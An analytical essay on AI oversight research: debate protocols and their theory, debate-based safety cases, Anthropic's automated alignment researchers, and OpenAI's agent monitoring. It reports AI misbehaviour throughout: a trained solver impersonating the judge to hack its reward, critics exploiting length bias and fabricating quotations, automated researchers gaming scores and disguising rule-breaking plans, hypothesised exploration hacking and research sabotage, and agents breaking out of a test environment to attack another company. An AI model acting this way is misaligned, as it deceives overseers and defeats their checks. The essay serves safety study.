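The obvious alternative is to use a weaker model as the judge, but it may be too weak to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts mostly noise. The gap between a small and a large language model may also be very different from the gap between a person and a superhuman system. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and only experiments with people can show whether people are above it.

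Choosing the task is difficult for a similar reason. If it is too simple, ordinary human feedback already works and debate adds nothing. If it is too hard, current models can't argue about it well enough for training to start.

### Weak judges who can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the full problem and the proposed solution. They scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro debated logic puzzles with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On their own, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge solved 12.5%. The judge scored 14 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the three pairings where debate helped, the gains ranged from 7 to 16 points, although changing the judge's instructions roughly halved the gain in one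 of them.

These results complicate Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, but debate had no effect in two of them. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at evaluation.

In those two pairings, the presence of a critic also made the judges check less. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16% to 31% under debate. It summarised the critic's objections instead of verifying them. Shah and colleagues warn of the same danger with human raters, who may defer to a persuasive AI assistant. A company that uses debate to supervise its models would need to measure how often judges check, since a judge who has stopped checking can still produce confident verdicts.

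The most recent evidence with human judges comes from Carro and colleagues. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate before people who knew little about the topics, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The gain in individual accuracy, described in section 1, didn't clearly extend beyond the question debated. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

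Combining several people's judgements looks more promising. In groups that took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Combining judgements could partly offset individual biases. Groups of AI judges showed no significant gain, whatever their size. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right belief gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. This is a concern for a plan that relies mostly on AI judges, though the effect reversed when the judges were different models.

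Whether debate works also depends on how much stronger the model is than its judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight in four games and found that, for a given gap in ability, it worked best in debate. Success still declined in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. The plan's assumption of gradual progress is therefore important, because debate is more likely to work if each judge is only slightly weaker than the model it supervises.

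### Training against a judge

Google DeepMind's own experiment from August 2026 comes closest to testing debate in the role the company gives it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never changed, so it could represent a previous-generation model overseeing its successor.

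One copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem. Another copy, Bob, criticised the solution, and the judge gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising after her accuracy started to fall. When she trained with Bob, the impersonation didn't appear, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

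That peak was only slightly higher. Alice reached 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for correct answers directly. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost to the imperfect judge, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they are right, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't stop training at the best moment.

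In early runs, however, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably lead the critic to exploit the judge. But a subtle flaw in a long contract may take more than 150 words to explain. Wells and colleagues, who ran similar experiments at about the same time, found that accuracy improved but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

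The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and her solutions more accurate, though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues had found when they used debate only for labelling. There is now some evidence that debate works better than a single critique, but only with a weak judge and trained debaters.

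Two smaller results matter for other versions of debate. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which is discouraging for Bowman's idea of letting the judge leave a question undecided. When the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob, he learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

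The experiment gives Google DeepMind's choice much better support than it had in April 2025, at least for mathematics. It doesn't show that debate produces feedback good enough to meet the definition of amplified oversight. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so Alice could earn a full reward for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to work without checkable answers, such as the contract, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

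## Google DeepMind's answer to unlocatable flaws, and what a guarantee from debate would require

Google DeepMind's mathematics experiments tested whether Bob could find mistakes in Alice's solutions and get a judge to see them. They give little evidence about mistakes that Bob cannot find, which the company has worked on mainly through theory. It had no solution as of April 2025, when Shah and colleagues called the search for rules that don't leave an opponent guessing where the flaw is "an area of active research".

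They also noted that an AI system that simply explains its own answer may give a convincing explanation in bad faith, and that debate improves on this only if honest debaters can defeat such explanations efficiently. The plan's preferred method therefore depended on a condition that nobody knew how to meet in general.

### Ways around the judge

Even a debate without obfuscated arguments would miss reasons that a model can't put into words, and Shah and colleagues don't explain how oversight should account for them. Developers could try to extract what the model knows instead of asking it to argue. In 2021 Christiano and others called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. They suggested that a better training signal might not solve it, and that developers might also have to restrict what kind of rule the model learns. A related idea is to train a model to draw the same conclusions from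 data that a person would, rather than on human labels for each case.

Developers can also look for a model's knowledge by checking for consistency. Contrast-consistent search, introduced in 2022, doesn't need people to supply correct answers. It searches a model's internal activations for a signal that behaves as truth should, in that it never marks both a statement and its negation as true. But many other features behave this way too. Suppose a detector accepts "this function can pay twice" and rejects "this function can't pay twice" whenever the function's name begins with a letter from A to M, and does the reverse for all other functions. The detector is consistent but detects nothing about payments. Shah and colleagues cite work by Farquhar and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that arbitrary features pass the consistency test as well as truth does. In practice, the method picked out whatever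 feature was most prominent in the data.

Language models can also imitate people and fictional characters, so a detector that finds beliefs may find those of a character the model is simulating. Shah and colleagues expect progress on these methods to come mostly from experiments, with little theory about when the methods will work. This helps explain why the company would rather fix debate than bypass it.

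### Writing out every step

Jonah Brown-Cohen, a core contributor to the April 2025 plan, has worked on three successive repairs. In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might need exponentially many computational steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

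In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob finds the false step by redoing the work himself. If the work takes T steps, either debater needs roughly T log T steps to play honestly. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is.

This remains possible when human judgements vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study that she thinks has a clear flaw. She also predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree with her. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Tiny errors in thousands of such predictions could add up, so the theorem sets a limit, K, on how strongly the conclusion can respond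 to them. The number of human judgements grows with K². This number is fixed for a given K, but it can be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million judgements to settle one objection. That figure comes from a mathematical proof and isn't a recommendation for practice, but it shows that the theorem is far from a usable procedure.

These rules exclude obfuscated arguments because a person must be able to judge every step and a debater must be able to check it. In the cryptographic example, Alice can't just assert that no number in a certain range divides the large number. She would have to write out every division, and she could never finish.

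The same rule applies to honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare it to making a programmer document how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection. The judge still reads very little, but the debaters have to write and check everything, which the original form of debate didn't require. The 2023 paper ends with a call for something in between, where the honest side always has an efficient strategy but doesn't need a complete argument that people could check.

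### Giving odds instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an attempt to deal with unlocatable flaws. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to choose one to attack, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from that probability. If Bob says 70%, for example, a "yes" earns the reward 70% of the time.
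2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed rule works out what these imply for the claim they support. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she wins points from him in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
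5. Alice picks one subclaim and the process repeats. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the calculation.

Suppose Alice claims that the payments software never pays twice because all ten of its modules are safe. One module is actually unsafe, but neither debater knows which. Bob has some reason to doubt the conclusion, so he gives it a probability of zero. He gives each module a 90% chance of being safe and says that exactly one is unsafe. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

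To win points from the modules, she must pick one and say whether Bob's 90% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, nine times out of ten the module is safe and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is unsafe and she loses 0.9. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also earns her nothing on average.

Bob can therefore win without finding the unsafe module, as long as he gives probabilities that Alice can't improve on. She can't improve on them without knowing where the flaw is, so Bob wins if neither debater can locate it. Under the old rules, Alice won in that case.

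But Alice may know more than she admits. If she planted the bug herself, she can pick a module she knows is safe and collect 0.1 every time. To prevent this, the theorem lets Bob question a copy of Alice and use what it knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not too much more computation than she has can give probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the true ones.

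This proof has two practical weaknesses. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is already about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to build him. The procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers at every step, and developers who had those wouldn't need debate, so training would have to find him some other way.

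### When one wrong part is enough

Bob can use the same trick to lie. Suppose all ten modules are safe, but he still gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each module 90%. Alice knows that the modules are safe, so she can pick any of them and win 0.1. Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion, but he is penalized for an error of only ten percentage points. With 1,000 modules instead of ten, he would be penalized for an error of only a tenth of a percentage point.

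The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that an honest Alice wins more when she finally catches Bob than she lost earlier.

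In their example of a stable argument, a drug is judged to work if most of the published studies support it. Suppose 66 of 99 studies do. The conclusion changes only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so ρ = 66 ÷ 17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, one wrong study among the 50 overturns the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

| Argument | Errors that overturn it | ρ | Debates needed over three levels (ρ³) |
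|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 of the 66 | about 4 | about 60 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Ten modules must all be safe | 1 of the 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Any one of three safeguards prevents a double refund, and all three work | All 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows roughly how many debates it takes to get a useful training signal if the argument has the same structure at all three levels. For the ten modules, that is as many debates as there are steps in the whole argument, so debate saves no work.

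The payments firm could make its argument more stable by adding redundant safeguards. If the refund function locks the record, the database rejects duplicates and a separate program blocks repeated payments, then the software is safe even if two of these fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for code review, where the programmer would supply enough tests that together they make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts each one. But the argument has to be stable at every level the debate might reach. The claim that the lock works may itself depend on twenty lines of code that must all be correct, which would make the argument fragile again.

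When an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, so the protocol doesn't lead the judge to accept it. But an honest Alice may also lose when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because the protocol has no way to separate true unstable arguments from false ones. Rejecting unstable arguments is a more precise version of the rule Leike was willing to accept for an automated researcher, which was to reject work that nobody could justify. Alice can use a long argument as long as it is stable, and she needs only one stable argument for each true claim.

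The restriction excludes most ordinary mathematical proofs, where a single false line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-verifiable proofs in these cases and using debate only for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They hope that every important question belongs to one of these two types. Software fits neither type very well, because one faulty line can make it fail, and judging whether it does what the customer wanted often requires a human.

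Even for stable arguments, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim she uses. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 90% of the time only if each of these conditions fails on no more than about one question in 12,800. Developers could still tell when training had failed, because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

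An early version of the 2025 paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version still leaves open how to use the protocol to train language models, but it recommends giving the two debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her. Google DeepMind's experiment with Alice as solver and Bob as critic followed the first recommendation, but Bob wrote objections instead of assigning probabilities, so the experiment didn't test the protocol.

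### A complaint the judge can check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen also co-wrote, offers a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either objects that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks one part to examine further. If his objection is correct, Alice loses at once.

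The judge can check this objection, but can't check a complaint that there is an error somewhere. Whether an argument would collapse if one of its 50 parts failed can be calculated, so Bob can prove that it would without knowing whether any part is false. He can't prove this about an argument that would survive such a failure.

If Bob can't object, he picks a part at random. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of her 66 must then be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of choosing one. For other kinds of argument, he chooses each part with a calculated probability. At every level, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part, so over d levels he has at least a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can reject. Repeating the debate enough times makes it almost certain that he catches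 her.

This is an advance on unlocatable flaws because Bob can come across one of the bad studies without suspecting that the conclusion is false. The guarantee also covers each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect their version to make training more stable, but that is a prediction from theory.

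They also prove that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If the best way to break down a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> questions to find a flaw. For example, if the best way to divide the payments argument is into ten essential modules, each with ten essential functions, each with ten essential steps, every protocol of this kind has to do about as much work as checking all 1,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano had called obfuscation a quantitative limitation, and Li and colleagues have now quantified it.

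Their limit applies when the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use any pattern in how they answer. Every theoretical paper on debate so far has made this assumption, and Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping it.

### Is the second debater necessary?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether debate should be the starting point. They doubt that it is realistic to expect two systems that have similar abilities and are properly motivated to oppose each other, with one of them truthful, as debate requires. The first doubt doesn't apply to the 2023 protocol, whose honest debater can beat a far more powerful opponent, but the other two apply to every version. If both copies of a misaligned model prefer to keep quiet about a flaw, no objection reaches the judge.

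Their alternative uses one AI system, which proves its answer to a verifier through a series of questions. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how to do this for computations that they can write down exactly. Nobody can write human judgement down as a program, which is partly why theorists introduced the second debater. Chen and colleagues show that one system is enough if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human answers were wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier has to ask people on the order of 100 questions.

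This is close to the stability condition. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because when a result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. So removing the second debater doesn't solve the problem of fragile arguments. Li and colleagues point out that the two approaches cover different cases. The single-system method needs the whole procedure fixed in advance, while debaters can decide how to divide up a problem as they go. That flexibility is a reason to keep the second debater for open-ended work such as writing a contract.

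Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that results based on human judgement are robust, since people make mistakes anyway. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters, but it doesn't help when an argument has one false step in 1,000. If ten engineers judged each step, a dishonest system could hide the error by misreporting only six of the 10,000 answers.

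They also consider answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern, for which the verifier needs to ask only one question, even if the result is fragile. This shows how much a protocol can gain by looking inside the black box. A standard mathematical method can put a database in this form, but it is much less clear how anyone could do the same for an engineer's opinion of a refund function.

### Four claims in a debate-based safety case

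Showing that a system is safe takes more than a debate protocol that makes lying a losing strategy. The most detailed account of what else is needed came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than from any of the three companies. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving consider a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. To show that the system is safe, the company would have to defend four claims.

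1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Solving obfuscation matters most for the second claim. As long as obfuscated arguments win, the equilibrium is dishonest. The first claim then makes things worse, because better training produces a more reliably dishonest model. The third and fourth claims also fail, because they start from an error rate the company no longer knows.

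Buhl and colleagues based the sketch on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished, and acknowledged that this protocol needs stable arguments. They didn't treat this as a direct threat to safety, because the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable. But if most important research questions have only unstable arguments, the company will have a safe system that it can't use for much. The second claim also requires people, or models that imitate them, to judge the final small questions reliably enough, and no protocol discussed here removes that requirement.

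The first claim is about training, where a debater might avoid trying certain strategies so that they are never rewarded. For example, Bob could withhold a devastating objection to Alice's work to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they don't know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back a better strategy. They strongly expect that developers will also need new ways of examining a model's internal workings. The company would therefore still have to rely on methods such as interpretability, even if debate were its central guarantee.

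### Limiting what a few errors can do

Buhl and colleagues make the last two claims, which concern deployment, easier to defend by choosing a setting that can tolerate some errors. One copy of the system advises researchers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Training continues throughout, so if the system starts to misbehave in new situations, the company can correct it before the errors accumulate.

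An error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. If the system answers 1,000 questions and the limit is 1%, up to ten answers may be sabotaged, and they could be the ten that matter most. The fourth claim is true only if even those ten can't do serious damage. A few bad research reports might not, if people check important results before acting on them. But the claim would fail if the model controlled the live payments system, because one wrong change could send out thousands of duplicate refunds before anyone retrained the model. The basic argument doesn't cover settings like this, though Buhl and colleagues discuss how to extend it to them.

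Li and colleagues' protocol could strengthen this part of the argument because it protects each question rather than only limiting the average error. The company would still have to show that its trained debaters follow the honest strategy and that the dangerous questions have stable arguments.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument based on their sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment researchers too often use safety cases to justify systems they have already built. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which includes the training method, the deployment setting and continued retraining in its argument from the start. But the sketch focuses on one danger, research sabotage, and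 a company would need to look for others.

### How much less the April 2025 plan promises

Shah and colleagues don't claim an equilibrium, an error rate or a limit on what errors could do, and they rely on their second line of defence to contain what debate misses. A safety case based on debate would require Google DeepMind to prove answers to several of the questions they leave open.

For the second claim, Google DeepMind would need a protocol that works for the tasks it cares about. The work since April 2025 provides one for tasks with stable arguments, but Google DeepMind would still have to find out how many of its tasks have them. The plan's own example, the long legal contract, may not have a stable argument. If one misplaced clause can defeat the client's purpose, the claim that the contract is sound depends on every clause, and debate may not save much checking.

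The safety case needs evidence that the debaters have explored enough that they are not missing a much better strategy. The plan partly conflicts with this requirement, because Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could limit how freely a model explores during training, so that it is less likely to discover ways of exploiting the reward. A company could restrict exploration when training a model for ordinary work and encourage it in debate, but it would then have to explain why the debate results still apply to the restricted model.

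The April 2025 plan includes continued training after release, which the third claim requires. Buhl and colleagues make it easier to show that this training covers enough situations by restricting the system to AI research questions that don't involve value judgements. The plan has no such restriction, and applies to systems that hold conversations, act on a user's behalf and do many kinds of skilled work.

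The two documents also treat honest errors differently. Google DeepMind's plan leaves them to ordinary safety engineering, so the company could carry out its plan for misalignment in full and still release software with a flaw that nobody had noticed. The safety case limits wrong answers whether or not the model knows they are wrong, so these errors would count toward that limit.

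## Automated researchers, monitoring and safety cases in the three companies' plans, 2025–2026

In 2022, OpenAI planned to hand alignment research over to an AI system. By 2026, Anthropic had AI systems doing some of this research, on problems chosen because a computer could score the results. OpenAI's 2026 statements dealt mostly with monitoring and containing AI agents, a different problem from judging whether the agents' conclusions are right.

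### Nine copies of Claude and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong generalisation, the hedge that OpenAI had tested in 2023. As in OpenAI's experiments, a small model taught a larger one, and the score was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered.

Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods, and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could run code, share results with the others on a forum, and submit methods to a server that scored them. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, the copies had recovered 97% of the gap. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

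The agents did best when each began with a different, vague hint, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without the hints, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the humans had. They also did worse when given a fixed workflow.

The 97% came from one set of chat tasks and two small models. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too simple to show an improvement, but it also says such agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models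 and data they are given.

A more basic difficulty is that calculating this score, like OpenAI's, requires the correct answers, and the agents checked it repeatedly while developing their methods. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that methods found this way could later train automated researchers to judge "fuzzier" work, such as the quality of a research plan. The second-best method shows the risk in this, because it did well on chat and mathematics but harmed performance on coding, and the harm could be detected only with the correct answers.

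The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the larger model to choose that answer. In coding, another was supposed to predict whether a program worked, but it ran the program against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified both entries. It concludes that people will have to inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results.

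Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from producing ideas to evaluating them. This could happen even if Leike is right that checking a proposal is easier than producing one. If a proposal costs a few hundred dollars to produce, even quick checks soon add up to more hours than people have. Anthropic also warns of an "alien science", in which ideas become too hard for people to verify.

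### Ten failures that a benchmark can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reported a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps.

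1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that copies a stronger model or uses benchmark data. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
3. The method trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
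4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and disqualifies the method if the model's general abilities have fallen too far.

Each benchmark score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. The evaluator combines these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by fitting one test and ignoring the others.

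For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases they also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the failure and a judge model scores the worst behaviour.

The study compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. In a second comparison, which avoids both problems, agents that started from a human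 idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, over 30 runs of each kind.

Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, which weakens the claim that the methods preserved general abilities. The methods still passed the evaluation because its sample was too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is strong evidence, but drops in all ten cases are probably not due to chance.

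Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. If each generation of models helped to align the next, this is the arrangement that would matter most. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimising for the audit itself, so any weakness in the audit was also a weakness in the training signal.

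### Why the study avoided scalable oversight

Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks because success is measurable, progress still depends on a slow cycle of human experiments, and this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. For the last reason, they cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass undetected. A benchmark tests whether a fix works without relying on that judgement.

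The study's examples of tasks that are hard to supervise are scalable oversight and eliciting a model's latent knowledge. Debate and its alternatives are meant to solve these problems, so the study automated a part of alignment research that doesn't need those methods. Neither of Anthropic's two studies used debate. The first checked its agents with a score, and the second used benchmarks, audits and monitors.

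That was a sensible place to start, and the results are much stronger evidence for automated alignment research than OpenAI had in 2022. But Leike, Schulman and Wu wanted an automated researcher to work on the problems people had not solved, and most of those have no benchmark.

### An unlocatable flaw in a research result

Like the fast primality test in section 2, a benchmark avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments because it can show that something is wrong without showing where. If an agent's method for reducing deception rests on a mistake that nobody can find, the trained model will still score badly, however convincing the agent's paper is.

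Suppose a company asks an automated researcher whether a new AI code reviewer can be trusted with codebases too large for people to check, such as the payments software. No benchmark measures this, so the automated researcher writes a report arguing, among other things, that the reviewer finds nearly all the bugs planted in small programs, that planted bugs resemble real ones, and that performance holds up as programs grow. The full argument relies on 400 experiments and inferences, one of which is wrong. A script that should have kept the test programs out of the reviewer's training data missed the ones with new file names, so the reviewer had already seen the answers. Neither the automated researcher nor the AI system that checks its report detects the error.

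A person who examines 20 of the 400 steps has a 5% chance of including the faulty one, and then still has to recognise the mistake. If nobody notices it, the company uses the reviewer to train its next coding model, and the reviewer approves code that pays refunds twice. This happens without deliberate deception by any of the systems. The damage can spread, because the next automated researcher may be built on that coding model. If each report has a 5% chance of containing an undetected serious mistake, a company that bases ten decisions on ten different reports has about a 40% chance of basing at least one on a mistake.

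A debate under the original rules would not help much, since the critic would have to guess which of the 400 steps to attack. The newer protocols would reject the report, because a single error is enough to overturn its conclusion. That protects the company, but the protocols would also reject a sound report built in the same way.

The company could instead ask for evidence that would still hold if a few parts of it were wrong. Several groups could test the reviewer on programs they had collected separately, so that one contaminated collection wouldn't undermine the result. The August study has some of this redundancy because it uses hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models. These checks would still all fail together if behaviour in tests didn't predict behaviour in use, and Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

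Monitoring the agents for misconduct addresses cheating rather than honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent had disguised a plan that broke the rules. The monitors could read the agents' written reasoning, where some agents described what they were doing, but an agent would not describe a mistake it didn't know it had made.

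The code monitor was also the same model as the automated researchers, so it may well miss the same problems. People can't easily replace it, because a single reviewer spending two hours on each of the 1,601 methods would need about a year and a half of full-time work.

### OpenAI's move towards monitoring

The work of OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team is probably the nearest successor to the company's AI-assisted evaluation of 2022. According to an undated job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, the team builds systems that are already in use, with recent examples including code review and action monitoring for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Code review checks the finished work, as the 2024 critic models did, while action monitoring checks what an agent does along the way, such as which files it opens or which commands it runs.

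The team also wants to use these systems' verdicts to train future models while keeping the oversight effective and independent. Those two aims are in tension, so both Leike and Google DeepMind wanted to keep some tests out of training.

A second OpenAI team works on honesty. According to another undated advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, the team studies "confessions", in which a model answers and then reports the shortcomings of its answer. This is close to Leike's aim of having AI systems tell people about all the problems they know of, and it likewise can't reveal mistakes the model hasn't detected. Both advertisements mention scalable oversight only in a list of useful experience for applicants.

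Events in the summer of 2026 gave OpenAI more reason to monitor its models. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks and used by a limited number of staff. It had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions. That month, OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which AI reviewers examine agents' reasoning and actions and refer worrying cases to people.

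This resembles the tiered monitoring in Google DeepMind's plan, except that Google DeepMind hoped to use amplified oversight for the hardest cases. No use of debate in training or monitoring turned up in OpenAI's public statements up to November 2026, though the company may use methods it hasn't described.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

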